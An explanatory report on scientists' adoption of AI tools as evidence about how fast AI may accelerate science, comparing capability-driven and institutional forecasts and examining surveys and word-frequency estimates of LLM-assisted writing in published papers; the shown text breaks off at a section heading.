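# Adoption of AI tools by working scientists as evidence on the pace of scientific acceleration

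## What do fast and slow forecasts of AI-accelerated science say about adoption?

Working scientists use two main kinds of artificial intelligence (AI). Specialised tools do one kind of scientific task. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shape into which a protein folds. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, read and write text and computer code, so scientists can use them for almost any desk task, from polishing a paragraph to writing an analysis script. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers have surveyed scientists about their use of language models, searched published papers for signs of AI-written text, and counted the papers that use AI as a method.

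These measurements bear on a dispute about how fast AI will accelerate science. Capability-driven forecasts assume that the pace of science follows what AI systems can do, so if the systems improve very fast, so does science. The institutional account holds that organisations, incentives, rules and human learning set the pace, whatever the systems can do. People sometimes cite scientists' uptake of AI as evidence for the institutional account.

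"Uptake" here covers both adoption and diffusion. Adoption is a scientist's decision to start using a tool, usually measured by the share of scientists or papers that use it. Diffusion is the slower change in working practices, organisations and rules that lets the tool have its full effect. A laboratory can adopt a chatbot in an afternoon and still be working out how to change its practices ten years later.

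### From capability to faster science

Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* gives one of the fullest forecasts based on AI capabilities. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes Claude, and he grants that AI companies praising AI "can come off like propagandists". He also calls his numbers guesses.

The five to ten years in Amodei's forecast begin only when "powerful AI" exists, which he thought might happen as early as 2026, or much later. He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, can control laboratory equipment through a computer, and runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. His later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeats this definition.

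Amodei then asks how much extra intelligence would help. He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics and argues that more intelligence does little where something else is scarce, just as more pilots don't help an air force that has run out of planes. He lists five limiting factors: physical processes take time, such as the growth of cells and animals; data may be missing; some systems are too chaotic to predict; laws, habits and governments constrain what people may do; and physical laws can't be broken. Amodei accepts that science has bottlenecks but claims that intelligence finds ways around many of them over time, for instance by inventing a test on cells that replaces a slow experiment on animals.

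In biology, he argues, a handful of discoveries, perhaps one a year, produce more than half of all progress. Most of them are techniques for measuring living things or intervening in them, such as genome sequencing and the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks talent limits the rate of these discoveries more than money or waiting time does. He notes that the same few people often make them, that the projects often start out small and unfashionable, and that many could have come years earlier. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to see that they could edit genes with it. Many of the discoveries are also independent of one another, so a large workforce could pursue them at once. He concludes that powerful AI would raise their rate at least tenfold and fit the next 50 to 100 years of biology into five to ten. He is very sceptical that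 a century of progress would fit into a single year, because some experiments have to follow others.

Amodei's forecast depends little on adoption in the everyday sense, such as individual biologists choosing to use chatbots. He has in mind a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments and has robots or people run them, much as the head of a laboratory directs graduate students. But whoever owns the robots, mice and microscopes has to let an AI system direct the work. Unless AI companies build enough laboratories of their own, the forecast depends on laboratories everywhere adopting AI far more deeply than for drafting and searching.

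Amodei says less about that step than about the others. He points out that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, that delays of about a year per drug are compatible with radical change within a decade, and that medicine has a good record of putting new treatments to use. All of this concerns finished treatments, and the vaccines are weak evidence of how quickly a university department would hand its experiments to a machine.

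### The route through an AI company

The scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, gets to fast science differently. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay that compares the scenario with its main rival, describes superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in *AI 2027* as emerging in relative isolation inside a research laboratory. In the scenario, AI systems first become superhuman at AI research. Large numbers of them monitor the experiments in which the company trains new models, stop the unpromising ones early, and give the freed computing power to the better ones. This produces better models, which do the same work even faster, in a loop usually called recursive self-improvement.

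At this stage, the loop requires only the AI company's own staff to adopt the tools, not chemists, hospitals or funding agencies. A survey finding that ecologists ignore language models would therefore not affect this half of the scenario, but evidence that AI company researchers get little from them would seriously weaken it.

The other sciences come in later, and they raise the same difficulty. A superintelligence working on a cure for a disease would depend on the same laboratories and clinical trials as Amodei's virtual biologist. *Lab vs. Life* suggests two replies that fast forecasters could make. AI may be flexible enough to fit into existing jobs, whereas earlier technologies made people reorganize the jobs. Or a few quick adopters, such as start-ups or lightly regulated countries, may get so far ahead that everyone else has to follow. Both replies are plausible predictions about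 adoption, but neither follows from the system's capability alone.

### Four stages, each with its own speed

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the slower forecast. It expects AI to transform the economy and society, but "on the timescale of decades". The word "normal" is slightly misleading, since Narayanan and Kapoor also apply it to electricity and the internet. They mean that AI will spread as other powerful technologies have.

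Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), says that impacts will be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, and that neither a disappointing new model nor an impressive one should change anyone's view of the thesis. They do not predict that AI will stop improving, but they think the limits that matter lie outside the AI system, so a better system does not remove them. Amodei also lists laws, habits and slow experiments among the obstacles. He and they disagree mainly about whether enough intelligence will get round most of these within a decade, as Amodei expects.

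The essay *AI as Normal Technology* divides the path from a new method to its effects into four stages. Narayanan's slides of the same title give each stage an example, a way to measure it and something that holds it back.

| Stage | What happens | Example | Measure | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers find new methods and capabilities | Language models | Benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) | Researchers herd around the same ideas |
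| Innovation | Companies turn methods into products | An AI code editor | Uplift studies (trials of how much a product helps its users) | Models can do a task without doing it reliably |
| Adoption | People and firms choose to use the products | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
| Diffusion | Organisations, laws and norms change | Software made to order for each user | Economic indicators | Organisational change, laws and norms |

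Narayanan's labels for the stages vary slightly. In conversation with the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly, he called the third stage "diffusion" and the fourth "adaptation". He considers the fourth stage the slowest under either name, because whole industries, and sometimes the law, have to adjust.

The stages also feed back into one another. *Lab vs. Life* illustrates this with two AI systems. AlphaZero played chess against itself and surpassed every human player after three hours of training. Waymo's self-driving cars took about twenty years to develop, because engineers had to test each version on real streets before they could improve the next. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that much of AI will develop more like the cars. New scientific knowledge often requires experiments on people, from drug trials to economic policy, and societies limit how fast anyone may run them. On this view,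 invention slows down without adoption.

The economist Tyler Cowen (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from different premises. *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* starts from cost disease, the tendency of sectors with little productivity growth to take up a growing share of the economy. Many of these sectors are governmental or depend on government subsidies, and Cowen expects them to be slow to adopt AI or slow to use it effectively. He does not single out science, though much academic research depends on public money.

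### What happened in the factories

The standard historical comparison is the electrification of factories. Steam-powered factories drew their power from one large central plant, and in O'Reilly's account, early attempts to electrify them brought little advantage. The large gains came after people realised that electricity could power many small, specialised machines. Factories that used these machines needed different floor plans, and workers and managers with different skills.

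The economist Brad DeLong's *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* summarises the economic historian Paul David's finding that factories needed nearly half a century to reorganise themselves around the dynamo, which dates from the 1870s. Around 1900, steam engines still supplied about 80 percent of the capacity for driving machinery, according to Devine (1983). David's 1990 paper puts the share of electric motors at less than 5 percent, a figure repeated in the newsletter essay *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. By 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor, that share had reached about 78 percent. An International Monetary Fund article (IMF, 2025) reports a similar delay for steam, citing the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that the gains from steam came only after 1830 and were later and smaller than historians had believed.

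The comparison is good but less clear-cut than it looks, because whether 45 years counts as slow depends on what one compares it with. The move from steam to electric drive is the textbook case of a slow technology, yet Devine, a historian of energy, describes it as "perhaps the most rapid and complete transition in energy use".

Adoption can also be a much weaker sign of change with chatbots than it was with electric motors. In factories, adoption and reorganisation lagged together. Few factories had motors in 1900, so an observer who counted them would have concluded that the electric age had barely begun. A chatbot needs no wiring or new building, so the number of scientists using one can rise quickly while their work stays the same.

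### Why access to a chatbot is not yet diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can release a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they say what matters is how many of them use it, for how long, and for what.

Their figures come from outside science. One study found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) in August 2024. Most used it rarely, so it was used in only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours, which would raise labour productivity by less than one percentage point. In an American Medical Association survey, a majority of doctors reported using AI, but the survey counted transcription of dictated notes as AI use. About 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent a year earlier. Almost a year after OpenAI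 released its "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7 percent of its paying users used them on a given day.

Narayanan told O'Reilly that the last example shows how far users' habits lag behind capabilities. Yet *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* also reports that use of the thinking models rose dramatically once OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched to them automatically. This product change immediately reduced an obstacle that had looked like slow human learning, even though users had learned nothing new. Some apparent barriers to diffusion may therefore be poor product design, which companies can fix quickly.

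### The argument from slow uptake

With both positions in view, the argument that people build on the behaviour of scientists is easy to state:

1. Scientists are taking up AI slowly.
2. If the capabilities of AI systems set the pace, scientists would be taking up AI fast.
3. Therefore, institutions set the pace.

Narayanan and Kapoor rely mainly on the history of earlier technologies, not on this argument. They count shallow use as support for their thesis, but they have also described adoption in science as already rapid, and they worry that AI could slow science down.

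The two premises imply only that capability does not set the pace. Concluding that institutions do requires ruling out every other constraint, including the speed at which cells grow. The second premise fits a forecast in which progress depends on laboratories everywhere much better than it fits *AI 2027*. It also assumes that present systems are already good enough to be worth a scientist's trouble. If a chemist ignores a tool because it is no use at the bench, capability is still setting the pace.

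Researchers have measured AI adoption in science in three ways: by counting the scientists who say they use AI, the papers whose wording shows signs of a language model, and the papers that use AI as a research instrument. These counts can differ widely for the same field in the same year. A scientist who asks a chatbot to tidy an abstract may be included in the first two counts but not the third, while one who runs a protein-structure model every day but writes without AI is included in the third but not the second.

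## How many scientists say they use AI?

The most direct of these counts comes from asking scientists. In general surveys from 2025 and 2026, the share who say they use AI ranges from 58 percent to almost 90 percent. This range is hard to interpret without knowing who answered and what they were asked.

### A poll of reluctant users

In June 2026 the journal *Nature* published a poll of 1,907 scientists, in which 25 percent said they used some form of AI model for research daily, 26 percent weekly and 15 percent monthly, while 34 percent said they never did. The figures come from BizPac Review (2026), which republished a report by the Daily Caller News Foundation. About two thirds of respondents therefore used AI, and about half of all respondents used it at least weekly. The four shares add up to 100 percent, so scientists who use AI less than once a month presumably chose "monthly" or "never".

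Many users have a low opinion of AI. Almost 48 percent of respondents felt negative about it, 30 percent felt positive and 22 percent were neutral. 63 percent thought the risks of using tools such as language models to analyse data and scientific literature outweighed the benefits. Even if that group included all the non-users, who made up 34 percent of the sample, another 29 percent of the sample must have used AI at least monthly while thinking its risks outweighed its benefits.

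Almost 60 percent of the poll's respondents believed they would lag behind if they did not use AI tools, which may be one reason scientists use them. Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student at the Queensland University of Technology, told *Nature* that anyone who wants to keep up is "left without a choice". Only 23 percent of respondents thought AI was currently having a positive effect on scientific research, and 31 percent thought the effect was negative.

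This makes it harder to infer the pace of science from uptake. A scientist who fears falling behind must believe that the tools give rivals some advantage, but the advantage may lie more in papers and grants than in discoveries. In the Horizons interview *It’s difficult for AI to achieve a high degree of precision*, the economist Marina Chugunova, who led a large survey of German researchers, says that the pressure to publish leads researchers to use language models to produce more articles of poorer quality. If she is right, adoption could be high and still rising without science getting any faster.

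Not everyone reports this pressure. In *ИИ в российской науке* ("AI in Russian Science"), Стрельцова, Юдин and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 leading Russian scientists. They had mostly taken up AI by choice, for practical reasons and with their colleagues' approval. Leading scientists may have less reason than doctoral students to worry about keeping up.

### Surveys that found more users

Other surveys from the same spring found larger shares. In May 2026, HSE University in Moscow ran an online survey of 1,209 Russian scientists, of whom 769 worked at universities, 318 at research institutes and 122 at both. According to CNews' summary of the results, *Масштабы и направления использования ИИ российскими учеными*, 85 percent already used AI in their work. Of the whole sample, 84 percent used generative AI and 27 percent used specialised tools. Even among those aged 70 or over, 71 percent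 used AI, compared with about 90 percent of those aged 44 or under.

In HSE interviews published the same year, however, the 30 scientists Стрельцова and colleagues spoke to thought that AI use in Russian science was still fairly limited and uneven, although many of their colleagues had some basic experience with it. Both findings can be true if most Russian scientists have tried a chatbot and few have done much with it. Deni Sugaipov similarly calls the survey's 85 percent "a measure of reach, not effectiveness" in the Gaidar Institute's *A high level of AI usage does not necessarily indicate its effectiveness* (2026).

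The share is also much smaller among organisations than among people. Стрельцова and colleagues report that 6.1 percent of Russian scientific organisations and 14.8 percent of higher education institutions used AI in 2024. In the European Union, 40.3 percent of scientific organisations did. These figures are two years older than the HSE survey, so the gap partly reflects growth. But scientists can also use chatbots on private accounts for years without their institutes adopting AI. The count of organisations is a little closer to what the previous section called diffusion.

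In the United States, the Association for Public Policy Analysis and Management (APPAM), a professional association for policy researchers, ran a survey from April 29 to May 20, 2026, that drew 322 responses (*2026 AI Survey*, 2026). The first question, printed in APPAM's *AI Survey Questions and Results*, asked which types of AI tools respondents had used for research or policy analysis in the past 12 months. 84 percent said they had used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Another 12 percent had used no AI tools, so about 88 percent had used at least one.

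The largest and oldest of these surveys dates from June 2024, when two German research organisations, the Max Planck Society and the Fraunhofer Society, invited all their employees to answer questions about AI tools at work. *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, analyses 6,215 complete responses from researchers. About a quarter (25.9 percent) used AI tools daily or more often, and 22.2 percent never used them for work, so roughly 78 percent used them at least sometimes. The institute also reports that 44.0 percent had used the tools "a few times or more". If this group includes the daily users, as the wording implies, then about a third of all the researchers counted as users despite having used the tools very little.

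### Regular use varies less

The headline shares look less contradictory once regular users are separated from occasional ones, though the surveys report frequency differently. In the HSE survey, 68 percent of the scientists who use generative AI use it at least weekly, including 35 percent who use it daily. Since 84 percent of the sample uses generative AI, about 57 percent of all the scientists surveyed use it at least weekly, including about 29 percent who use it daily.

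APPAM reports that 33 percent use AI tools daily or almost daily and another 32 percent at least weekly. But the frequency question had no "never" option, so non-users either chose the lowest option, "less than once every 3 months", which 17 percent selected, or skipped the question. If they skipped it, the percentages describe only users and need to be multiplied by 88 percent to get shares of all respondents. The table therefore gives a range for APPAM.

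| Survey | Any use | At least weekly | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature*, June 2026 | 66% | 51% | 25% |
| HSE, May 2026 (generative AI only) | 84% | 57% | 29% |
| APPAM, April–May 2026 | 88% | 57–65% | 29–33% |
| Max Planck and Fraunhofer, June 2024 | 78% | not reported | 26% |

The shares in the first column differ by as much as 22 percentage points, but those for daily use differ by no more than eight. Most of the disagreement is about occasional users, because a small change in the question can change whether they count as users. Saying that about half of scientists use AI weekly, and a quarter to a third daily, gives a safer rough idea of how many have made it part of their routine than any of the headline figures.

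In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed over 600 scientists and found that nearly half used some form of AI every day, a far higher figure than in the other surveys. The study is a collaboration between Google, its AI laboratory Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Google has a commercial interest in the result. The figure may still be right, but a difference this large needs support from a survey without that interest.

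Even scientists who use AI every week may spend little time on it. *How researchers use AI*, on the website of Austria's agriculture and environment ministry (BMLUK), reports a survey in which over 80 percent of respondents used ChatGPT. The median time respondents spent using AI for research was about one hour a week, and some heavy users raised the average.

### What counts as using AI

Before ChatGPT became common, "AI" in a questionnaire could cover a lot of older software. In a 2024 Oxford University Press survey, summarised by Стрельцова and colleagues, 76 percent of researchers used AI. The two most common kinds were machine translation, at 49 percent, and chatbots, at 43 percent. The share of researchers counted as AI users could therefore be 76 percent or 43 percent, depending on whether machine translation counts as using AI.

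The distinction between AI in general and generative AI matters much less in the newest surveys. In the HSE survey, 85 percent used any AI and 84 percent used generative AI, so almost nobody used only the older kind. The distinction still matters for comparisons over time. The 2024 German survey covered AI tools in general, so comparing its 78 percent with HSE's 84 percent for generative AI will probably understate how much chatbot use has grown.

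The verb in the question also matters. Anthropic surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March 2026, and over 80 percent had tried chatbots in their research, according to PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026). "Tried" includes people who quickly gave up. A survey of scientists who write code avoided counting such people as users by sending them to the same part of the questionnaire as those who had never tried AI tools, according to *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026).

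Surveys that ask about a narrow use of AI produce low figures. In 2025, *Nature* polled 5,000 researchers about writing papers with AI. They generally thought it acceptable to use a chatbot to prepare manuscripts, but relatively few reported doing so, according to a summary by Library Learning Space (2025). Those who did often said they had not disclosed it. If researchers don't disclose AI use in their papers, some may not report it in a survey either, which would make the true share higher than the reported one.

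Wording alone cannot explain the whole range, though. In a 2025 survey by the publisher Elsevier, 58 percent of researchers said they had used AI tools for work. Another publisher, Springer Nature, surveyed over 1,000 researchers that year with the firm TBI Communications, and 69 percent said they used AI tools "frequently or occasionally" in research or publishing (Trivedi, Matricardi and Kaindl, 2026). Elsevier's figure is 11 points lower, even though having ever used a tool is the easier condition to meet. The two publishers must have reached rather different groups of researchers.

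Publishers report some of the lowest shares, even though they sell AI products to researchers and benefit from the impression that everybody uses them. The way they present their figures is more of a worry than inflation. *How AI is transforming researchers' daily work* (Evans 2026), an article on Elsevier's website, reports that 58 percent of researchers have used AI for work and that 61 percent use it to find and summarise new studies. These cannot both be shares of all researchers, because the second figure is larger than the first. The second is presumably a share of users only, in which case about 35 percent of all researchers use AI in this way, rather than the 61 percent a hurried reader would take away.

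### How volunteers distort a survey

Most of these samples are people who saw an invitation to a survey about AI and chose to answer it. APPAM advertised its survey on social media, in its newsletter and in an email from its president, and nonmembers could also respond. A third of the respondents were doing research on AI itself or planned to. That share may be normal among policy researchers in 2026, or the survey may have attracted people who already cared about the topic.

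The survey of scientists who program has the same weakness, which its organisers acknowledge. They recruited through mailing lists in their professional networks, according to *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025). Recipients could forward the link, so nobody knows how many people received it or what fraction replied. Of 1,272 responses, 868 remained after the organisers removed incomplete ones and those from people who did not qualify.

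Invented numbers can show how far such a process can shift the result. Suppose a country has 10,000 scientists, 6,000 of whom use AI, and all of them receive an invitation to a survey about AI. The users find the subject interesting, so 15 percent of them reply, compared with 5 percent of the non-users.

- Replies from users: 15 percent of 6,000, or 900.
- Replies from non-users: 5 percent of 4,000, or 200.
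- Share of users among the replies: 900 out of 1,100, or 82 percent.

The survey result is 82 percent when the true share is 60 percent, even though every scientist received an invitation and everyone who replied told the truth. Inviting more scientists would not correct the error. With 100,000 invitations and the same reply rates, the survey would get 11,000 replies and the result would still be 82 percent.

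In general, if users are *k* times as likely to reply as non-users, the odds of use among the replies (the number of users divided by the number of non-users) are *k* times the true odds. In the example, the true odds are 6,000 to 4,000, or 1.5, and *k* is 3, so the odds among the replies are 4.5. A survey that finds 85 percent has odds of about 5.7. If its *k* were 3, the true odds would be about 1.9 and the true share about 65 percent, almost exactly what the *Nature* poll found. Nobody has measured *k* for any of these surveys, so this calculation does not correct the HSE figure. But a difference in reply rates between users and non-users could account for the whole gap between the HSE and *Nature* figures.

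Surveys can also understate AI use, because people with a grievance answer them too. Two thirds of the written comments that respondents added to APPAM's question about barriers to AI use were negative. The *Nature* poll may have understated use in this way. Its respondents were mostly gloomy about AI, whereas in the German survey 40.6 percent thought AI tools offered society more opportunities than risks and only 22.2 percent thought the reverse, though the two surveys asked different questions in different years. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition also found that people who use AI tend to think better of it, so a poll that attracts critics will probably attract non-users as well. If 80 percent of scientists used AI and non-users were twice as likely as users to answer, a poll would show 67 percent using it.

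Small samples also add random error. The Microbiology Society's *What do microbiologists think about artificial intelligence (AI)?* (2026) reports that 79 percent of its 63 respondents use AI in their research. Even if those 63 people were a random sample of all microbiologists, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way, compared with about two for a random sample the size of the *Nature* poll. These margins do not account for bias from who chose to reply, which is the larger worry for most of these surveys.

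Inviting an entire workforce, as the two German societies did, ensures that the invitation does not favour enthusiasts, but how much this helps depends on how many people answer. If 9,000 of the 10,000 scientists in the invented country replied, the survey would find at worst 67 percent instead of the true 60, even if everyone who did not reply was a non-user. At a low response rate, the error could be much larger. The institute's summary describes the respondents as broadly representative of the two organisations but gives no response rate. Even if respondents match their colleagues in every characteristic that the personnel department records, they may still be more interested in AI.

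Pollsters who study the general public have a better method. For *Polling on AI usage* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI worked with the polling company Ipsos, which recruits a panel of US adults by drawing home addresses at random. Self-selection is a smaller problem with such a panel because people don't join by following a link about AI, though those whom Ipsos approaches can still refuse. To do the same for scientists, a pollster would need a reasonably complete list of them, and a publisher's list of authors or an association's list of members includes only some scientists.

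### Do successive rounds measure growth?

Repeated surveys by publishers seem to show rapid growth in AI use. Elsevier's 58 percent in 2025 was up from 37 percent the previous year, according to Evans. *Elsevier reports*, an article in Eindhoven University of Technology's newspaper, Cursor, gives the earlier figure as 34 percent and the 2025 sample as 3,200 researchers worldwide, 87 of them in the Netherlands. Elsevier's own figure is the more natural one to quote, but the three-point discrepancy is a reason not to rely on the exact size of the rise.

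Either way, the rise is large. If similar people had answered the same question in both survey rounds, about a third of the researchers who had not used AI in 2024 would have started using it within a year.

It is harder to establish whether the people surveyed were similar. Elsevier surveys both academic and corporate researchers. In 2025, 33 percent of corporate researchers did not yet use AI for work, according to SelectScience's *New Elsevier survey finds one in three corporate researchers have not yet* (2025), so 67 percent did, compared with 58 percent of the whole sample. A round with a larger share of corporate researchers would therefore show higher use even if nobody had changed their habits. The gap between the groups is too small for this to explain a jump of 21 points by itself, but a change in the mix of countries could add to the effect.

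A constant bias would distort a comparison between two years less than a single survey's result. If AI users were twice as likely as non-users to reply in both years, the odds would be too high by the same factor in both, and the ratio between them would still be correct. On Elsevier's figures, the odds that a researcher had used AI rose from about 0.6 to about 1.4. The increase is slightly bigger if the starting point is 34 percent. The odds therefore more than doubled, provided that the bias, the question and the mix of respondents stayed the same. The bias may well have changed, because a survey about AI attracts different people once AI has become ordinary.

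Wiley, another publisher, surveyed nearly 5,000 researchers in over 70 countries in 2024. The widely repeated finding that 45 percent used AI tools in their research covers only the first 1,043 respondents, according to The Decoder's *Scientists see potential in AI, but hesitate to embrace it, survey finds*. People who answer early may differ from those who answer after two reminders, so the figure could be a shaky baseline. A later round would need to be compared with the full 2024 sample, or early respondents compared across both rounds.

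The HSE survey also gives evidence of growth, without relying on a comparison of two samples. Of its respondents, 76 percent had learned to use generative AI services only in the past two years. People misremember dates, but not by enough to explain this result. Most of the Russian scientists who now use a chatbot in their work therefore cannot have started before mid-2024.

### The British attempt at a baseline

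The United Kingdom has commissioned the National AI in Research survey, which should remove some of these difficulties. RAND Europe, a policy research institute, describes the project in *AI in research* and is to run the first full round. The UK Metascience Unit is funding the survey, which is one of the actions in the government's AI for Science Strategy.

The plan is to repeat the survey over time, so that later rounds can be compared with a baseline. It distinguishes several categories of AI and covers all stages of research, which should prevent translation software and protein models from being counted together as a single "yes". It is meant to reach researchers in many disciplines and at all career stages. RAND Europe tested the questions in a pilot, paying particular attention to whether people understood them. The sponsor does not sell AI tools, but it is a government with a strategy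 for promoting AI in science, so it has some stake in the results.

The project page describes the first round as upcoming and gives no results. It also doesn't explain how RAND Europe will choose whom to invite. If the survey goes out as an open link, its first figure will have the same weakness as most of the figures above, and the changes between rounds will be more useful than the level of AI use reported in any single round.

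## How much of the published literature was written with language models?

Several groups of researchers have searched published papers for words that language models use unusually often. These searches detect only one use of AI, writing, but they cover millions of papers and don't depend on scientists choosing to answer a survey.

The traces that large language models (LLMs) leave in text are too faint to show whether one helped with any single paper. Authors wrote "delve" and "intricate" long before ChatGPT. Lee (2026) points out in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* that software for detecting machine-written text is unreliable on edited text and biased against people who write English as a second language. But a sudden jump in the frequency of words like "delve" across a large collection needs an explanation, so researchers estimate what share of the collection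 has passed through an LLM, without trying to identify which papers have.

### One equation with one unknown

*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) examined abstracts from PubMed Central, an American archive of open-access biomedical papers. The ordinary word "these" appeared in 50 percent of the abstracts from December 2025, but would have appeared in only 33 percent if the trend of 2018 to 2022 had continued. Language models use "these" more often than human authors do, so some of the abstracts were presumably written or edited with one.

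The two main methods for working out how many start from the same equation:

observed share = (1 − α) × human share + α × machine share

Here α is the fraction of texts that a language model has worked on. The human share is the percentage of texts containing the word when people write alone, and the machine share is the percentage when a model has written or rewritten the text. Solving for α gives:

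α = (observed share − human share) / (machine share − human share)

For "these", the observed share is 0.50 and the human share is 0.33. Nobody knows the machine share, because nobody knows which models scientists use or what they ask them to do. The answer depends heavily on what one puts in its place:

- With no assumption about the machine share, one can only subtract, and at least 17 percent of abstracts went through a model.
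- A machine share cannot exceed 100 percent, so α must be at least 0.17 / 0.67, or 25 percent.
- If the machine share were 84 percent (an invented figure), α would be 0.17 / 0.51, or 33 percent.
- If it were 67 percent (also invented), α would be 0.17 / 0.34, or 50 percent.

The first and most cautious approach is the excess-word method. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, borrowing the idea from studies of excess deaths during the COVID pandemic. They took 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024, drew a straight line through each word's frequency in 2021 and 2022, and extended it to 2024. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often in 2024 as projected.

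They then checked whether such jumps happen every year. By their criteria, 454 words were unusually frequent in 2024. The previous record was 190, in 2021, and almost all of those were words for things, such as "remdesivir", that authors needed to write about the pandemic. Almost all of the 2024 words were style words, mostly verbs and adjectives, which no new research topic would explain.

Any single style word identifies few abstracts, so Kobak and colleagues counted the abstracts that contained at least one word from a set. For a set of 291 rare words, the share of such abstracts was 13.6 percentage points higher than expected. For a separate set of ten common words, including "crucial" and "notably", it was 13.4 points higher. Averaging the two, they concluded that a language model had processed at least 13.5 percent of the 2024 abstracts. The true share is probably higher, since a model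 can rewrite an abstract without using any of the chosen words, or add one to an abstract that would have contained one anyway.

### Making the machine text

The mixture method measures the share of text written by language models. Liang, Zhang and colleagues describe it in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025). They took paragraphs from papers older than ChatGPT, had a language model reduce each one to an outline, and then had it expand the outline into a full paragraph. This gave them human and machine versions of the same content, so differences in vocabulary could not come from differences in topic.

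For every word, Liang and colleagues recorded the share of human sentences and the share of machine sentences that contained it. They used these shares to calculate the probability of any new sentence if a person wrote it, P(x), and if a machine did, Q(x). Each probability is a product over the whole vocabulary, with the chance that a word is present for each word the sentence contains and the chance that it is absent for each word it lacks. If a fraction α of the sentences in a new collection is machine-written, the probability of each sentence is (1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x). They add up the logarithms of these probabilities over all the sentences and choose the α that makes the total largest, which is the maximum-likelihood estimate.

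With only one word in the vocabulary, the procedure gives the same answer as solving the equation for "these". With thousands of words, no single value of α fits them all exactly, so maximum likelihood selects the value that makes the observed words most probable.

Liang and colleagues tested the method by mixing known amounts of machine text, from 0 to 25 percent, into papers from 2022, and their estimates were off by less than 3.5 percentage points. The method does seem to overestimate slightly, since it gives 2.4 to 3.4 percent machine text, depending on the field, for November 2022, when almost no one could have used ChatGPT yet. The tests with mixed text also used the team's own prompts, so they don't measure how accurate the method is when scientists use other models or prompts.

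### The estimates so far

Liang and colleagues applied the method to 1.12 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv and 15 journals of the *Nature* group, dated January 2020 to September 2024. ArXiv and bioRxiv are preprint servers, where scientists post papers before peer review. By September 2024, the estimates for abstracts ranged from 7.7 percent in mathematics to 22.5 percent in computer science.

These are percentages of sentences, not of abstracts. A result of 22.5 percent could mean that a model rewrote every sentence in 22.5 percent of the abstracts and none in the rest, or that it rewrote about two sentences out of nine in every abstract.

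The newest estimate from a very large sample comes from Kyle Siler's *The diffusion of large language models in published academic articles* (2026), which appeared in the journal *PNAS*. Siler analysed the full texts of 7.3 million articles published by Elsevier, Frontiers, MDPI and PLoS between 2020 and 2025. He identified 228 words whose use rose sharply after 2022 in a pattern consistent with the use of language models, and scored each article by how often it used them. He estimates that language models influenced 12 percent of articles in 2023 and 57 percent in 2025. The influence ranged from slight effects on the wording to a model writing most or all of the article.

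Siler's estimate is based on how far the distribution of these scores has shifted since before ChatGPT. Holzwarth and colleagues argue that this estimate is still too low, because it assumes that human and machine texts never have the same score. The scores do overlap, since a model-edited article with no more marker words than an ordinary article from 2021 looks human.

Holzwarth and colleagues get higher figures for 1.19 million biomedical papers. They start from Kobak's list of words and search for a set so large that nearly every text a model has edited will contain at least one of them. They consider the resulting lower bound on the share of model-edited papers tight enough to serve as an estimate. It is 77 percent of full papers in 2025 and 89 percent in December of that year.

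They tested this estimator on simulated papers and recovered the true share to within two percentage points. But they gave the simulation the correct human frequencies. With real papers, they have to forecast how people would have written in 2025 without language models, and the simulation does not test that forecast.

Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, estimates that more than 10 percent of papers published in 2024 across all fields contained LLM-assisted text. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) applies Kobak's approach to engineering abstracts for two successive years.

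| Study | Texts | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kobak and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts | | at least 13.5% | |
| Gray | Full papers, all fields | | over 10% | |
| Liang and colleagues | Computer science abstracts | | 22.5% of sentences (September) | |
| *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* | Engineering abstracts | | 15.3% | 26.9% |
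| Siler | Full articles, four publishers | 12% | 36% | 57% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts | 9% | 31% | 53% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Full biomedical papers | 19% | 52% | 77% |

### How much of the rise is real?

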